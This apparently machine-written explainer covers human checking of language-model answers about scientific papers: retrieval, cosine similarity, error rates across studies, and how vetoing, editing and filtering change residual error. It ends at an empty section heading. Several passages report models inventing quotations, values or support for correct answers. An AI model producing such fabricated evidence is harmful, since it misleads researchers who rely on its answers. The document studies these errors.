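# Human review of retrieval-augmented answers about scientific papers: catching fabricated support, and its cost

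## How a language model answers questions about papers, and where a person checks it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write an answer. Researchers use it to ask the same question of hundreds or thousands of scientific papers, such as whether a study had a control group, how many people took part, or which statistical test it used. For each paper the model returns an answer, often with an explanation and a quotation, and a person decides what to keep. That decision matters because a language model can write a fluent answer that the paper does not support, even when it is given the paper's text. Munikoti, Acharya and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier generation of models in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Document Reasoning* and found that the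 models justified their answers with made-up evidence even when they had retrieved passages to use.

Researchers who survey a literature do this work when they want to know how common a practice is. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how well papers in computational linguistics describe the people who rate machine-written text, including how many there were, whether they were paid, and how far they agreed. They annotated 284 papers by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answer some of the same questions for the rest of a corpus of 1,891. Systematic reviewers, who collect every study on a question and grade each one, can have models fill in the grading checklist. For *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5 mini and four open models, using a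 21-item yes-or-no checklist for studies that sort people into groups by how they change over time. Dataset builders want the data inside papers in structured form. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system in which researchers correct what the model extracts and their corrections are used to improve later extractions.

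Human oversight is also policy for systematic reviewers. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, written for Cochrane and three other organisations that work on evidence reviews, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) tell reviewers to use AI with human oversight and to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. When Cochrane announced the statement, it added that reviewers should justify using AI.

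### An invented paper and one question

Suppose a team has a language model write 200 leaflets for hospital patients and hires three annotators, people who label or score material by hand, to rate how clear each leaflet is. The team publishes a 9,000-word paper, which we'll call the leaflet paper. A survey author wants to know whether the leaflet paper reports agreement between annotators, because the average of their scores means little if the three score the same leaflet very differently.

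The relevant sentences are "Where annotators differed, they discussed the leaflet and settled on one rating" in Section 4 and "On the 50 practice leaflets, mean pairwise Cohen's kappa was 0.58" in Appendix B. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The authors therefore report agreement only for a practice round, not for the 200 leaflets their results are based on.

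Whether the right answer is yes or no depends on a rule that somebody has to set beforehand. Mei and colleagues asked nearly the same question ("Is interrater agreement reported?") and told their annotators to give credit for any information at all. The leaflet paper earns a yes by that rule, but a reviewer who wanted agreement reported for the ratings behind the results would record a no. Language models can misapply such rules. One item on the checklist that van der Kuil and colleagues used required authors to give group sizes for every statistical model they had tested, and the language models often answered yes when the authors had given them for only some. What follows uses the lenient rule, so the right answer is yes.

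### From the PDF to the model's answer

A program first has to convert the PDF to plain text, and it can merge columns or drop equations. If it loses an appendix, no later step can recover it. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system and had scientists test it on their own papers. The team repaired the converted text partly by hand because they wanted to study the language model's errors, not the converter's. A reviewer with a thousand papers is unlikely to make such repairs.

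Next the program cuts the text into chunks, short stretches that it stores and retrieves as units. The chunks of van der Kuil and colleagues are 1,000 words long, with an overlap of 50 words so that a passage on the boundary keeps some of its surroundings. The leaflet paper makes nine of them. An embedding model, a separate model trained for this purpose, then turns each chunk into a vector: a list of numbers, often thousands of them, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model turns the question into a vector too. The program can now score every chunk against the question by cosine similarity:

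$$\text{similarity}(q, c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\|q\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *c* is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so that only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

The calculation is easier to follow with made-up vectors of two numbers instead of thousands. Suppose the question is (3, 4), which has length 5. The chunk with the Section 4 sentence about annotators who differed is (5, 12), with length 13, so its score is (15 + 48) / (5 × 13), or 0.97. The chunk with Appendix B, which contains the kappa, is (4, 3), with length 5, so its score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A chunk about the annotators' pay, at (1, 0), scores 0.60. The Section 4 chunk ranks just ahead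 of the one with the kappa. Real systems have the same weakness because cosine similarity measures closeness of topic, and a passage can be very close to a question's topic without answering it. If a system passed on only the top chunk, the model would not receive the kappa of 0.58.

Van der Kuil and colleagues give the model the ten highest-ranked chunks, up to about 10,500 words. A paper as short as the leaflet paper fits entirely within those chunks, so the ranking excludes nothing and any mistake comes from how the model handles the text.

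The system of Martin-Boyle and colleagues divides papers much more finely, into single sentences. It first fetches the 12 sentences most similar to the question. The KeyBERT tool then picks key phrases from the best matches, and the system adds them to the question. This helps because scientists and papers often use different words for the same thing. Somebody may ask about "noise", for example, when the paper says "acoustic emissions". If one of the 12 sentences mentions Cohen's kappa, the longer query can include that phrase and will probably match Appendix B better. The system uses the longer query to fetch more sentences, up to a total of 60, which keeps the prompt within the model's limit of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The added phrases can also make the search worse. If all 12 sentences are about how the annotators settled their differences, the key phrases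 will be too, and the system will fetch more sentences on the wrong topic. At 25 words a sentence, 60 sentences come to 1,500 words, a sixth of the leaflet paper, and the model can answer properly only if that sixth includes Appendix B.

Retrieval does not require vectors. Mei and colleagues gave their model the abstract, the introduction and any sections that matched a list of keywords, including "annotator" and "Cohen's kappa". This method would give the model Appendix B, but the researcher has to predict which words the relevant sections will use.

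The program then joins the retrieved text, the question and a set of instructions into one prompt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues label every sentence with its paper, section and an ID number. They instruct the model to name the paper and section it draws on, to quote directly where it can, and to say when the text does not contain an answer. Their model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model small enough to run on local machines, so institutions can use it when their security rules bar sending papers to outside services. It was well behind the best models even when the study appeared, which matters when judging its answers. Van der Kuil and colleagues instruct their model to always give a brief rationale, then quoted evidence, then YES or NO, which a program reads and stores. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero so that a repeated question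 should get the same answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left it at 0.7.

An instruction to quote only adds text to the prompt. The model still generates the quotation token by token, like the rest of its answer, so the quotation may only resemble the retrieved sentence or may have no counterpart in the paper.

### What can be wrong with an answer

In a good answer about the leaflet paper, the model would answer "yes", explain that the authors give a mean kappa of 0.58 for 50 practice leaflets, and cite the sentence from Appendix B. The judgment is the model's answer to the set question, in this case "yes".

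A hallucinated judgment is one that the model presents as the paper's content but that the paper does not support. The leaflet paper reports agreement in Appendix B, but if that appendix never reached the prompt, a model may well write "no, the authors report no agreement". A confident "yes" would also be a hallucinated judgment if the paper gave no agreement figure anywhere.

Fabricated support is a quotation, number, passage or reference that the model offers as evidence but that either does not exist or does not contain what the model claims. The model might answer "yes" and quote "Agreement was high (kappa = 0.81)", which is not in the leaflet paper. Or it might quote the genuine sentence from Section 4 as proof that the authors report agreement, when that sentence only describes how they dealt with disagreement. The grading instructions in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review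 Generation* (2026), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, also count evidence as hallucinated if it is absent from the paper under review or misrepresents it. In both leaflet examples the "yes" is correct, so anyone who scores only the yes or no will count them as successes.

An omission is relevant content of the paper that the answer leaves out. "Yes, kappa was 0.58" is true, but most readers will wrongly assume it measures agreement on the 200 leaflets. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate correctness from completeness for this reason, since an answer can have either without the other. A wrong answer calls for checking its details against the source, while an incomplete one calls for further questions or better extraction.

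### Existence, presence and support

A checker can ask whether the source exists, whether the passage appears in it, and whether the passage supports the judgment.

A reviewer can check that a cited paper exists by looking up its title or identifier. This is unnecessary for a PDF the reviewer supplied, but answers sometimes cite other papers, and those are worth looking up.

If the model quotes word for word, a program can search the paper for each quotation, which would expose the invented kappa of 0.81. The search doesn't work for paraphrases, and Mei and colleagues' prompt let the model give either a short quote or a paraphrase as its reason. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Anthropic service that links each reference to exact character positions in the source document.

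Checking whether a passage supports an answer requires reading it with some understanding of the subject. The Section 4 sentence is in the paper, but it does not show that the paper reports agreement, and the checker has to know that settling differences is not the same as measuring agreement. Onweller and colleagues, who study cited reports that AI agents write from web searches, used another language model to check support and calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the stated facts. The agents did much worse on the facts than on the links. The topic check is looser than a search for the passage, since a page about annotator agreement would pass even if the agent had made up the kappa value.

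A judgment can be true even if it fails the support check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, separates factuality (whether the claim is true) from attribution (whether the cited evidence entails it). The "yes" that rests on Section 4 is true but badly attributed. A reviewer who rejects it because of the bad quotation, without checking Appendix B, rejects a correct answer.

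Answers of "no" are even harder to check, because there is usually no passage to look up. The graders in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion* may mark a comment about missing content as needing no evidence. That is reasonable for grading, but a reviewer who wants to confirm that a paper contains no agreement figure has to search the whole paper. Mei and colleagues told their model to answer "NA" or "No or N/A" when unsure, so a recorded "No or N/A" can mean that the paper did not report the information, that the relevant section was not in the prompt, or that the model could not tell.

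### What the reviewer does with the answer

Editing means correcting an answer, as when the reviewer adds "practice round only" to the entry for the leaflet paper. Filtering means removing a class of answers by a rule. For example, Mei and colleagues tested the model on 125 papers and published its results only for questions on which it had matched human annotators more than 75% of the time. They included the agreement question, on which it had matched them 78% of the time. Vetoing means rejecting one answer after looking at it.

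Suppose a model answers the agreement question for 100 papers and gets 20 wrong. Researchers decide which answers are wrong by comparing them with a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct, usually other people's readings of the same papers. If the reviewer rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, the catch rate is 75%. Accepting the other five is overreliance, which means taking the machine's answer when it is wrong. If the reviewer also rejects 8 of the 80 correct answers, the false veto rate is 10%.

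The residual error, the share of answers still wrong after review, depends on what happens to the 23 rejected answers. If the reviewer switches each one from yes to no or from no to yes, 15 become right and 8 become wrong. Together with the 5 wrong answers the reviewer accepted, that leaves 13 of the 100 wrong. If the reviewer deletes the rejected answers instead, 5 of the remaining 77 are wrong, or about 6.5%, and 23 papers have no answer.

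## How often the answers are wrong, and in what way

Published error rates for models' answers range from almost zero to about four in five. Differences between older and newer models explain some of that range, but much of it comes from what researchers asked, what they counted as one answer, and whose answers they treated as correct.

### Recent models on supplied papers

Even recent models do badly on some questions of judgment. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested three systems, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5. They gave each system the PDFs of 102 papers that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. For each paper, the systems had to judge whether the plume mattered to the argument or only came up in passing. All three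 recognised the 18 papers in which it mattered, but they also wrongly included between 40% and 79% of the 84 that mentioned it in passing. A researcher who relied on one of their lists would have to read between 52 and 84 papers to find those 18. The correct labels came from an earlier review led by Schultz. Another specialist might label a few papers differently, but probably not as many as the thirty or more that each system got wrong.

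Models do better at copying out facts that a paper states. Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extract data from 125 clinical studies and compared the results with what human reviewers had recorded for published systematic reviews. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are right) with recall (the share of the reference values that the model found):

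$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference holds 100 values and a model returns 80, of which 72 are right, precision is 90%, recall is 72% and F1 is 0.80. The three models had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, and the scores depended more on the material than on the model. Claude scored 0.76 on studies of oral cancer tests and 0.90 on antibiotic trials, while the best and worst models differed by no more than about 0.05 on any one collection. Instructions could affect scores even more. When the team removed the hints, rules and examples from one form about diagnostic tests, Claude's score on it fell from 0.72 to 0.25. The team had refined those instructions on papers from the same collections, so another team starting a new review would probably get somewhat lower scores.

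*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of young people who needed a second knee-ligament reconstruction. Each model filled in a 48-field form for each study. To produce the reference answers, two medical students filled in the same forms independently, and a surgical resident checked the version they agreed on. Each model got about 85% of the 384 fields fully right, about 6% wrong and about 9% incomplete, for example by giving a mean without its range.

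The study used two models in the hope that they would make up for each other's mistakes. Its abstract reports that at least one model was fully right in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its results table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Neither model was fully right in the other 45 fields. GPT-5.2 fell short on 56 fields and Gemini on 58, so if their errors were unrelated, both would have fallen short on about 56 × 58 / 384, or 8. The two models tend to fall short on the same fields, so a second model offers much less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

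### Two verdicts on Elicit

Elicit is a commercial service that runs language models over uploaded papers and puts the answers in a table. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit and GPT-4o in July 2024 against data that two people had extracted independently from 30 articles. They asked each tool for each article's study population, study design and a result specific to the review, which made 90 answers per tool. Elicit scored 92% on both precision and recall, and GPT-4o scored 91% and 89%. Most errors were in the review-specific results, where Elicit succeeded 77% of the time and GPT-4o 80%.

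A few weeks later, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) reported much worse results in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. They used Elicit to extract seven items from each of 20 clinical trials and compared its answers with summaries from a nursing-research platform, where one trained reviewer writes each summary and another checks it. Only 4.3% of the 140 answers conflicted with the summaries, but 45.7% left out something important. On the effects of treatment, 19 of the 20 answers were incomplete.

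Different grading rules account for some of the gap. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer with one missing data point as a success, because a human extractor would already have that point. Bianchi and colleagues put answers that lacked important data in a separate category. They also asked for a full account of the treatment and its effects, where a tool can omit more than it can when answering a question about study design. Elicit now advertises 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions, but that figure does not cover results.

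### Per item, per claim, per answer

Suppose a model writes that the leaflet paper had three annotators, that they practised on 50 leaflets, and that their mean kappa in that round was 0.85. The kappa should be 0.58, but the other two claims are right. The error rate is then 33% per claim and 100% per answer. If the form records only whether the paper reports agreement, yes or no, the error rate is zero.

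The error rate is even higher when counted by paper, because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. In one run from *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, Llama 3.3-70B, an older open model, got every field right for only 4 of the 33 papers that reached the extraction stage. Even a model that gets each of the benchmark's six extraction fields right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all six right for only 0.7⁶, or 12%, of papers, the same share as 4 of 33.

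In *HALLUHARD* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues had models answer specialist questions and cite their sources. On research questions with web search switched on, 30% of the claims they checked from Claude Opus 4.5 failed, as did 53% of those from GPT-5.2. These rates aren't comparable with the 85% for knee surgery, because the models had to find the papers themselves and often could not open the PDFs, and half the questions came from papers with few citations.

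*Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (Ceresa, Bertolini and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's research centre, evaluates whole answers. The team built a RAG system on the Commission's in-house AI platform, and subject experts scored its answers from 0 to 5. For papers on digital models of the human body, nine of 15 answers scored 4 or 5, meaning they were correct with at most minor gaps. Three scored 2 or 3, and three scored 0 or 1. The same system scored about 0.85 on a standard set of yes-or-no medical questions.

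The error rate also depends on the denominator. *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test in which Claude 2 extracted 14 properties of chemical catalysts from each paper, and a doctoral student checked 25 papers. The false positive rate was 35% for single answers and 19% when the program asked five times and combined the replies. False positives included invented values and correct numbers with the wrong units. This rate compares them only with the blanks that Claude correctly left blank, and ignores every value it extracted correctly. As a share of all answers, false positives made up about 11% for single answers and 5% for combined ones.

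Wu and colleagues also had Claude 2 answer 35 set questions about each paper. The student found no invented content in 875 answers, and the team concluded that the hallucination rate was below 0.5%. Their accuracy and recall figures imply, though, that the paper contained nothing relevant to the question in about 790 of those cases. In the other 87 or so, Claude gave a complete answer only 57% of the time.

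Omitted rows can change a result even more. *Fit for purpose* (2026), a conference abstract on extracting trial results, reports Claude's accuracy with and without them. The table lists it with other results that depend on what is counted.

| Study and system | Counted one way | Counted another way |
|---|---|---|
| *Fit for purpose*, Claude | 68.3% of the efficacy values it returned were correct | 19.4% were correct once 55 omitted rows count |
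| Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 85% of fields were fully correct | 0 of 8 papers were correct in all 48 fields |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit | 92% of answers were right, allowing one missing data point | 89% of answers were complete |
| Ceresa and colleagues, in-house system | 60% of 15 answers scored 4 or 5 | 47% of 19, if the four table questions the team dropped count as failures |

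### Where the errors enter

An answer can be wrong because the model never received the right passage, the software garbled the passage before the model received it, the model misread it, or the model made something up. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Ceresa and colleagues found that their system missed relevant chunks and sometimes retrieved pieces of a paper's reference list instead of its content. When an expert asked for a summary of the papers on microplastics, the answer left out one about using earthworms against microplastics. In response, the team built a version that queries each document separately. It retrieved more of the relevant content, but it was slower and cited papers unrelated to the answer.

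Conversion and chunking also damage the papers' text. The same team found that their chunks split large tables, so the model could not extract the information correctly. *PageRecall* (2026), a paper on answering questions from scientific literature, describes equations that disappear when software converts the PDF to text. The developers used a question about one such equation while building their system. As they revised their prompts, the system got it right, then wrong, then right again, although the equation was missing from the text throughout. The correct answers must have come from guessing or from the model's training.

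*Sci-MMR* (2026) breaks down the errors of eight models that had to find their own evidence in scientific images. The model never reached or located the evidence in 40% of the errors, had the evidence but did not use it properly in another 14%, and misinterpreted what it found in 27.5%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, and they would differ for a short paper that fits entirely in the prompt.

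*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of errors made after the text is retrieved. It describes an AI system, built on a small model of 8 billion parameters, that writes peer reviews. The system reads a paper section by section and logs claims, questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in this log. Two people audited 120 of these review points, from 30 papers, and the 172 log entries those points cited. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper.

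Two points in the review went beyond the log, while 22 log entries misreported the paper. Nineteen points failed at least one of the two checks, and at least 17 of those relied on an incorrect log entry. Most of the failures therefore came from errors in the log rather than from the system's reasoning. Anyone who checked the review only against the log would have passed nearly all of it.

Many of the bad entries contained a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of those misreadings involved tables with merged or multi-level headers. In other entries, the system copied the results correctly but added an explanation that isn't in the paper. These additions are easy to miss because the numbers are correct.

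An audit of what a system wrote down cannot reveal the problems it missed. Fang and colleagues also ran ProReviewer on 115 papers, each containing one logical error that Gurevych and Nils Dycke had planted for an earlier study. Its reviews mentioned the error in 27% of cases. Sometimes the error appeared in the system's log but not in its review.

Models seem to rarely invent information when they have the paper. Of the 180 answers that Helms Andersen and colleagues checked, five contained a value that appears nowhere in the article. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), on cancer research, reports no hallucinations or distortions from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers each. With only 75 answers per model, the true rate could still be almost 4%. A conference abstract on clinical trials, *Comparison of GPT 5 models for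 artificial intelligence AI assisted data extraction* (2026), likewise describes invented values as uncommon and attributes most errors to extracting too little or too much.

Studies seem to disagree about hallucination partly because they define it differently. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested three older models on 58 trials and counted a field as hallucinated if the number was right but the unit was wrong, or if the answer was too vague. Even with this broad definition, they reported omission as the main problem, and every model had high precision but poor recall.

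Omission is also the error that newer models have reduced most in at least one field. In *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications*, which covers 21 papers, GPT-4o got 5% of the parameters wrong and missed 26%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3% wrong and missed 1%. In the cancer study, however, the larger models left out more than the smaller ones did.

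When the model has to find its own sources, unsupported content is much more common. On HALLUHARD's research questions, 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had content that the cited source did not support, while only 7% had a faulty reference. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 52% and 6%.

### Questions that fail most

Models make mistakes with tables even when retrieval works. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test set of questions about long documents, separates questions about what a table contains from questions that require comparing or analysing its values. Nine models averaged 25 percentage points lower on comparison questions than on content questions, and 28 points lower on analysis questions. Similar gaps remained when the researchers gave the models the correct pages. In *PageRecall*, the system had to fill in tables of its own and got only about 24% of the cells right. The developers blamed misread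 numbers in dense tables and values that the system had to combine across several levels of header.

Accuracy scores often leave out figures. Ceresa and colleagues removed questions about figures before scoring the answers because their system could not read figures. In the 30-article comparison, human extractors had measured some values from graphs in four cases, and the scoring did not penalise the tools for missing them. A reported accuracy score may therefore not cover information that a paper shows only in a plot.

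Systems also do poorly when a paper doesn't contain the requested information, and many tests don't cover this case. Every item in the 30-article comparison had an answer in the paper, so the 92% doesn't measure how Elicit handles missing information. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), whose worked examples come from the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, includes questions that the document cannot answer. The system answered 54% of them anyway. Instructing it to abstain when the answer was missing cut this to 25% but raised refusals on answerable questions from 6% to 28%. This is a serious problem for surveys of reporting practices, where the finding is often that a paper does not report something.

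Agreement with human readers varies most with how much interpretation a question needs, so an average over all questions would hide large differences. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered the same set of questions about 536 papers. Both agreed with the human reading every time on whether a paper explicitly states the purpose of its model. When asked to sort the authors' disciplines into sub-categories, GPT-4.1 agreed 32% of the time and GPT-5 37%.

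### Whether the reference standard was right

The two GPT models also disagreed on about half of those sub-categories. When no two readers agree, the categories may be unclear, and an "error" may be a defensible reading that was scored against a different defensible reading.

Kosuri and colleagues tried to find out how often that happens. They took 52 of their studies, most of them chosen because they included the lowest-scoring fields, and went through all 1,003 places where a model and the human reference differed. A language model proposed a cause for each and an expert in review methods checked every label. They put 30% down to the model and left 2% undecided. The other 68% came from the reference, the instructions or the scoring:

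- In 27% of all the differences the human entry was wrong, blank or falsely marked "not reported".
- In 24% the human reviewers had followed an unwritten convention, such as calculating a standard deviation that the paper does not state.
- In 11% the question had two reasonable answers.
- In 6% the answers meant the same thing in different words.

The models themselves made 298 of the errors. Of these, 138 were omissions, and the other 160 were values attached to the wrong treatment group, time point or similar.

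Other reference standards have similar gaps. Bianchi and colleagues found that Elicit gave correct information missing from the human summary in 29% of their comparisons. They added a category for this only during peer review. Human extraction errors are also common in published work. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a check of 201 reviews in which two thirds of the meta-analyses had at least one such error.

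The two-thirds share of false alarms may not hold for all reported model errors, because Kosuri and colleagues picked most of their sample for its low scores and the expert started from labels that a model had suggested. They also looked only at disagreements. If a human reviewer and a model both copied a number from the wrong column, the scoring program recorded a match, which made the model look better, and nobody looked at it again. A search of this kind can find only the reference errors that made a model look worse.

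## What editing, filtering and vetoing can and cannot repair

A reviewer who vetoes sees the question, the model's answer and usually a quotation, and decides only whether to keep the answer, without replacing it if it is rejected. The record should mark the gap as a veto, because a blank can later be mistaken for "not reported", which adds a false "no" to the survey. A researcher who filters never looks at the individual answers. Editing takes more work than vetoing, because the reviewer has to find the right answer as well as notice the wrong one, but only editing can restore something the model left out.

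### What a veto leaves behind

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before review, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false veto rate. The reviewer accepts a share *e*(1 − *c*) that is wrong and a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) that is correct. If the rest go, the residual error is the wrong share of what remains:

$$\text{residual error} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong. The reviewer vetoes 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. This removes 60 wrong answers and leaves 40, but it also removes 45 correct answers and leaves 855. Of the 895 remaining answers, 4.5% are wrong, so review has more than halved the error rate.

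Vetoing lowers the error rate whenever *c* is larger than *f*. A reviewer who rejected answers at random would have equal *c* and *f*, and would shorten the record without lowering its error rate. As models improve, a larger share of vetoes falls on correct answers. If only 2% of the answers were wrong, the same reviewer would veto 12 wrong answers and 49 correct ones. The residual error would fall to 0.9%, but four out of five vetoes would be mistakes.

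The 60% is made up, and real catch rates depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. Recognising one correct figure took some knowledge of how companies count emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of the workers rejected it.

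These workers were not specialists, and each percentage comes from only a few tables. Still, a single catch rate can hide a kind of error that reviewers mostly miss. For the leaflet paper, treating the practice-round figure as agreement on all 200 leaflets is an error of this kind, while a kappa of 0.85 in place of 0.58 is easy to catch.

### Correcting instead of deleting

If the same reviewer reverses each rejected yes-or-no answer, the 60 caught errors become right, but the 45 correct answers that were rejected become wrong. With the 40 errors that the reviewer accepted, that leaves 85 wrong answers in 1,000, or 8.5%, hardly better than the original 10%. If only 2% of the answers had been wrong to begin with, reversing would leave 57 wrong and nearly triple the error rate. Reversing helps only if the reviewer rejects more wrong answers than correct ones.

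A careful editor goes back to the paper before changing anything. If *r* is the share of rejected answers that the editor then gets right, the residual error is

$$e(1-c) + (1-r)\,[\,ec + (1-e)f\,]$$

The term in square brackets is the share of answers that the reviewer rejects, here 105 of 1,000. With *r* at 90%, about 10 of those end up wrong, and the residual error is about 5%. This is slightly higher than the 4.5% from vetoing, but the record now has about 950 correct answers instead of 855, and no gaps. The higher error rate is usually worth accepting in a survey that needs an answer for every paper.

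Beck and colleagues made half of their workers enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% in the other group, and even that small difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The study's abstract still presents the drop in rejections as a harm, because more errors got through.

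Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a much higher error rate than in most of the recent extraction tests. When only one answer in ten is wrong, a reviewer has many more chances to reject a correct one, so a requirement that makes people less willing to reject answers could help more than it did here. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people review and correct the answers, so that nobody can avoid extra work by accepting one. The corrector could also restore correct answers that the reviewer had rejected.

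### The papers nobody opens

Suppose a researcher wants every paper that reports agreement between annotators, but checks only the papers for which the model answered "yes". Of 1,000 papers, 100 qualify. The model flags 120, 85 of them correctly. A perfect reviewer vetoes the 35 false positives, so every paper left on the list qualifies. But the reviewer never sees the other 15 qualifying papers, because they are among the 880 that the model rejected.

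Review has raised precision from 71% to 100%, but recall is still 85%. This helps very little if someone only wants to know how common the practice is, because the count was 20 too high before review and is now 15 too low. Review can even make a count worse. If the model had flagged 100 papers, 85 of them correctly, its 15 false positives would have offset its 15 misses, and vetoing the false positives would have reduced a correct total of 100 to 85.

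Somebody has to read papers that the model rejected to find the ones it should have accepted. Mei and colleagues checked both accepted and rejected papers when selecting papers for their survey. Three models voted on whether each paper was about generating long texts and whether it included a human evaluation of the results. Of the 356 accepted papers that the team picked for annotation, 72 did not belong. The team also checked 50 papers that the models had rejected for lacking a human evaluation, and 3 of them had one.

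They report a false negative rate of about 6%, but that figure is the share of rejected papers that the models should have accepted. The false negative rate is the share of qualifying papers that the models missed, and estimating it requires both checks. The models rejected 1,729 papers for lack of human evaluation, and about 104 of those (6%) should have been accepted. The models accepted 1,891 papers, of which about 1,509 qualify if the annotated sample is typical. They therefore missed about 104 of 1,613 qualifying papers, or 6.4%. The two rates are close here, but in the example of the 120 flagged papers, the 15 misses are 1.7% of the rejected papers and 15% of the qualifying ones.

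Three errors in a sample of 50 are also a weak basis for an estimate. The true number of missed papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 290. And the check did not cover another 4,788 papers, which the models had rejected for not seeming to be about long texts.

### Dropping whole questions

Once they had their papers, Mei and colleagues applied their 75% rule to the model's answers. Thirteen of the 31 questions passed. Average accuracy was 71% over all the questions and 85% over those 13.

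The filter does not correct errors in the answers to questions that pass. The model differed from the human annotation 22% of the time on whether a paper reports agreement between annotators, and errors presumably remain in the published results at about that rate. Some of those differences may be human mistakes, since the team's newer annotators matched the lead authors on only 81% of yes-or-no questions in a training round on five papers.

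A bigger problem is that high accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly every answer is "no". None of the papers the team annotated by hand used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs. The model scored 100% on that question, but so would a program that always printed "no". The table compares the model with such a program on eight of the questions that passed.

| Does the paper report... | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
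|---|---|---|
| a power analysis | 100% | 100% |
| a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 94% | 90% |
| removing bad annotations | 90% | 94% |
| ethics review | 88% | 89% |
| restrictions on who could annotate | 83% | 86% |
| earlier work that justifies the qualities rated | 81% | 74% |
| payment | 78% | 71% |
| agreement between annotators | 78% | 54% |

The last column comes from all 284 hand-annotated papers rather than the 125 used for testing, so differences of a few points mean little. But the model did no better than a constant "no" on power analysis, bad annotations, ethics review and restrictions on annotators. Some papers do report the last three, and the model may have missed many of them, but readers can't tell from the accuracy score. The model most clearly showed some skill on the agreement question, which barely passed. A survey of reporting practices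 would do better to filter by how many of the true "yes" papers the model found.

The cutoff is also less precise than it looks. With 125 papers, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The team kept a question on which the model scored 76% and dropped two on which it scored 74%, but the test can't show that the model was really better at the question the team kept.

Another rule is to keep answers that several models agree on. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a system for annotating historical documents, treats agreement between independent models as the sign of a reliable answer and has people settle conflicts. This lets through any error that the models share. GPT-5.2 and Gemini tended to fall short on the same fields in the knee-surgery studies, and at least two of three models had voted to include each of the 72 papers that did not belong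 in Mei and colleagues' sample.

### Who should answer first

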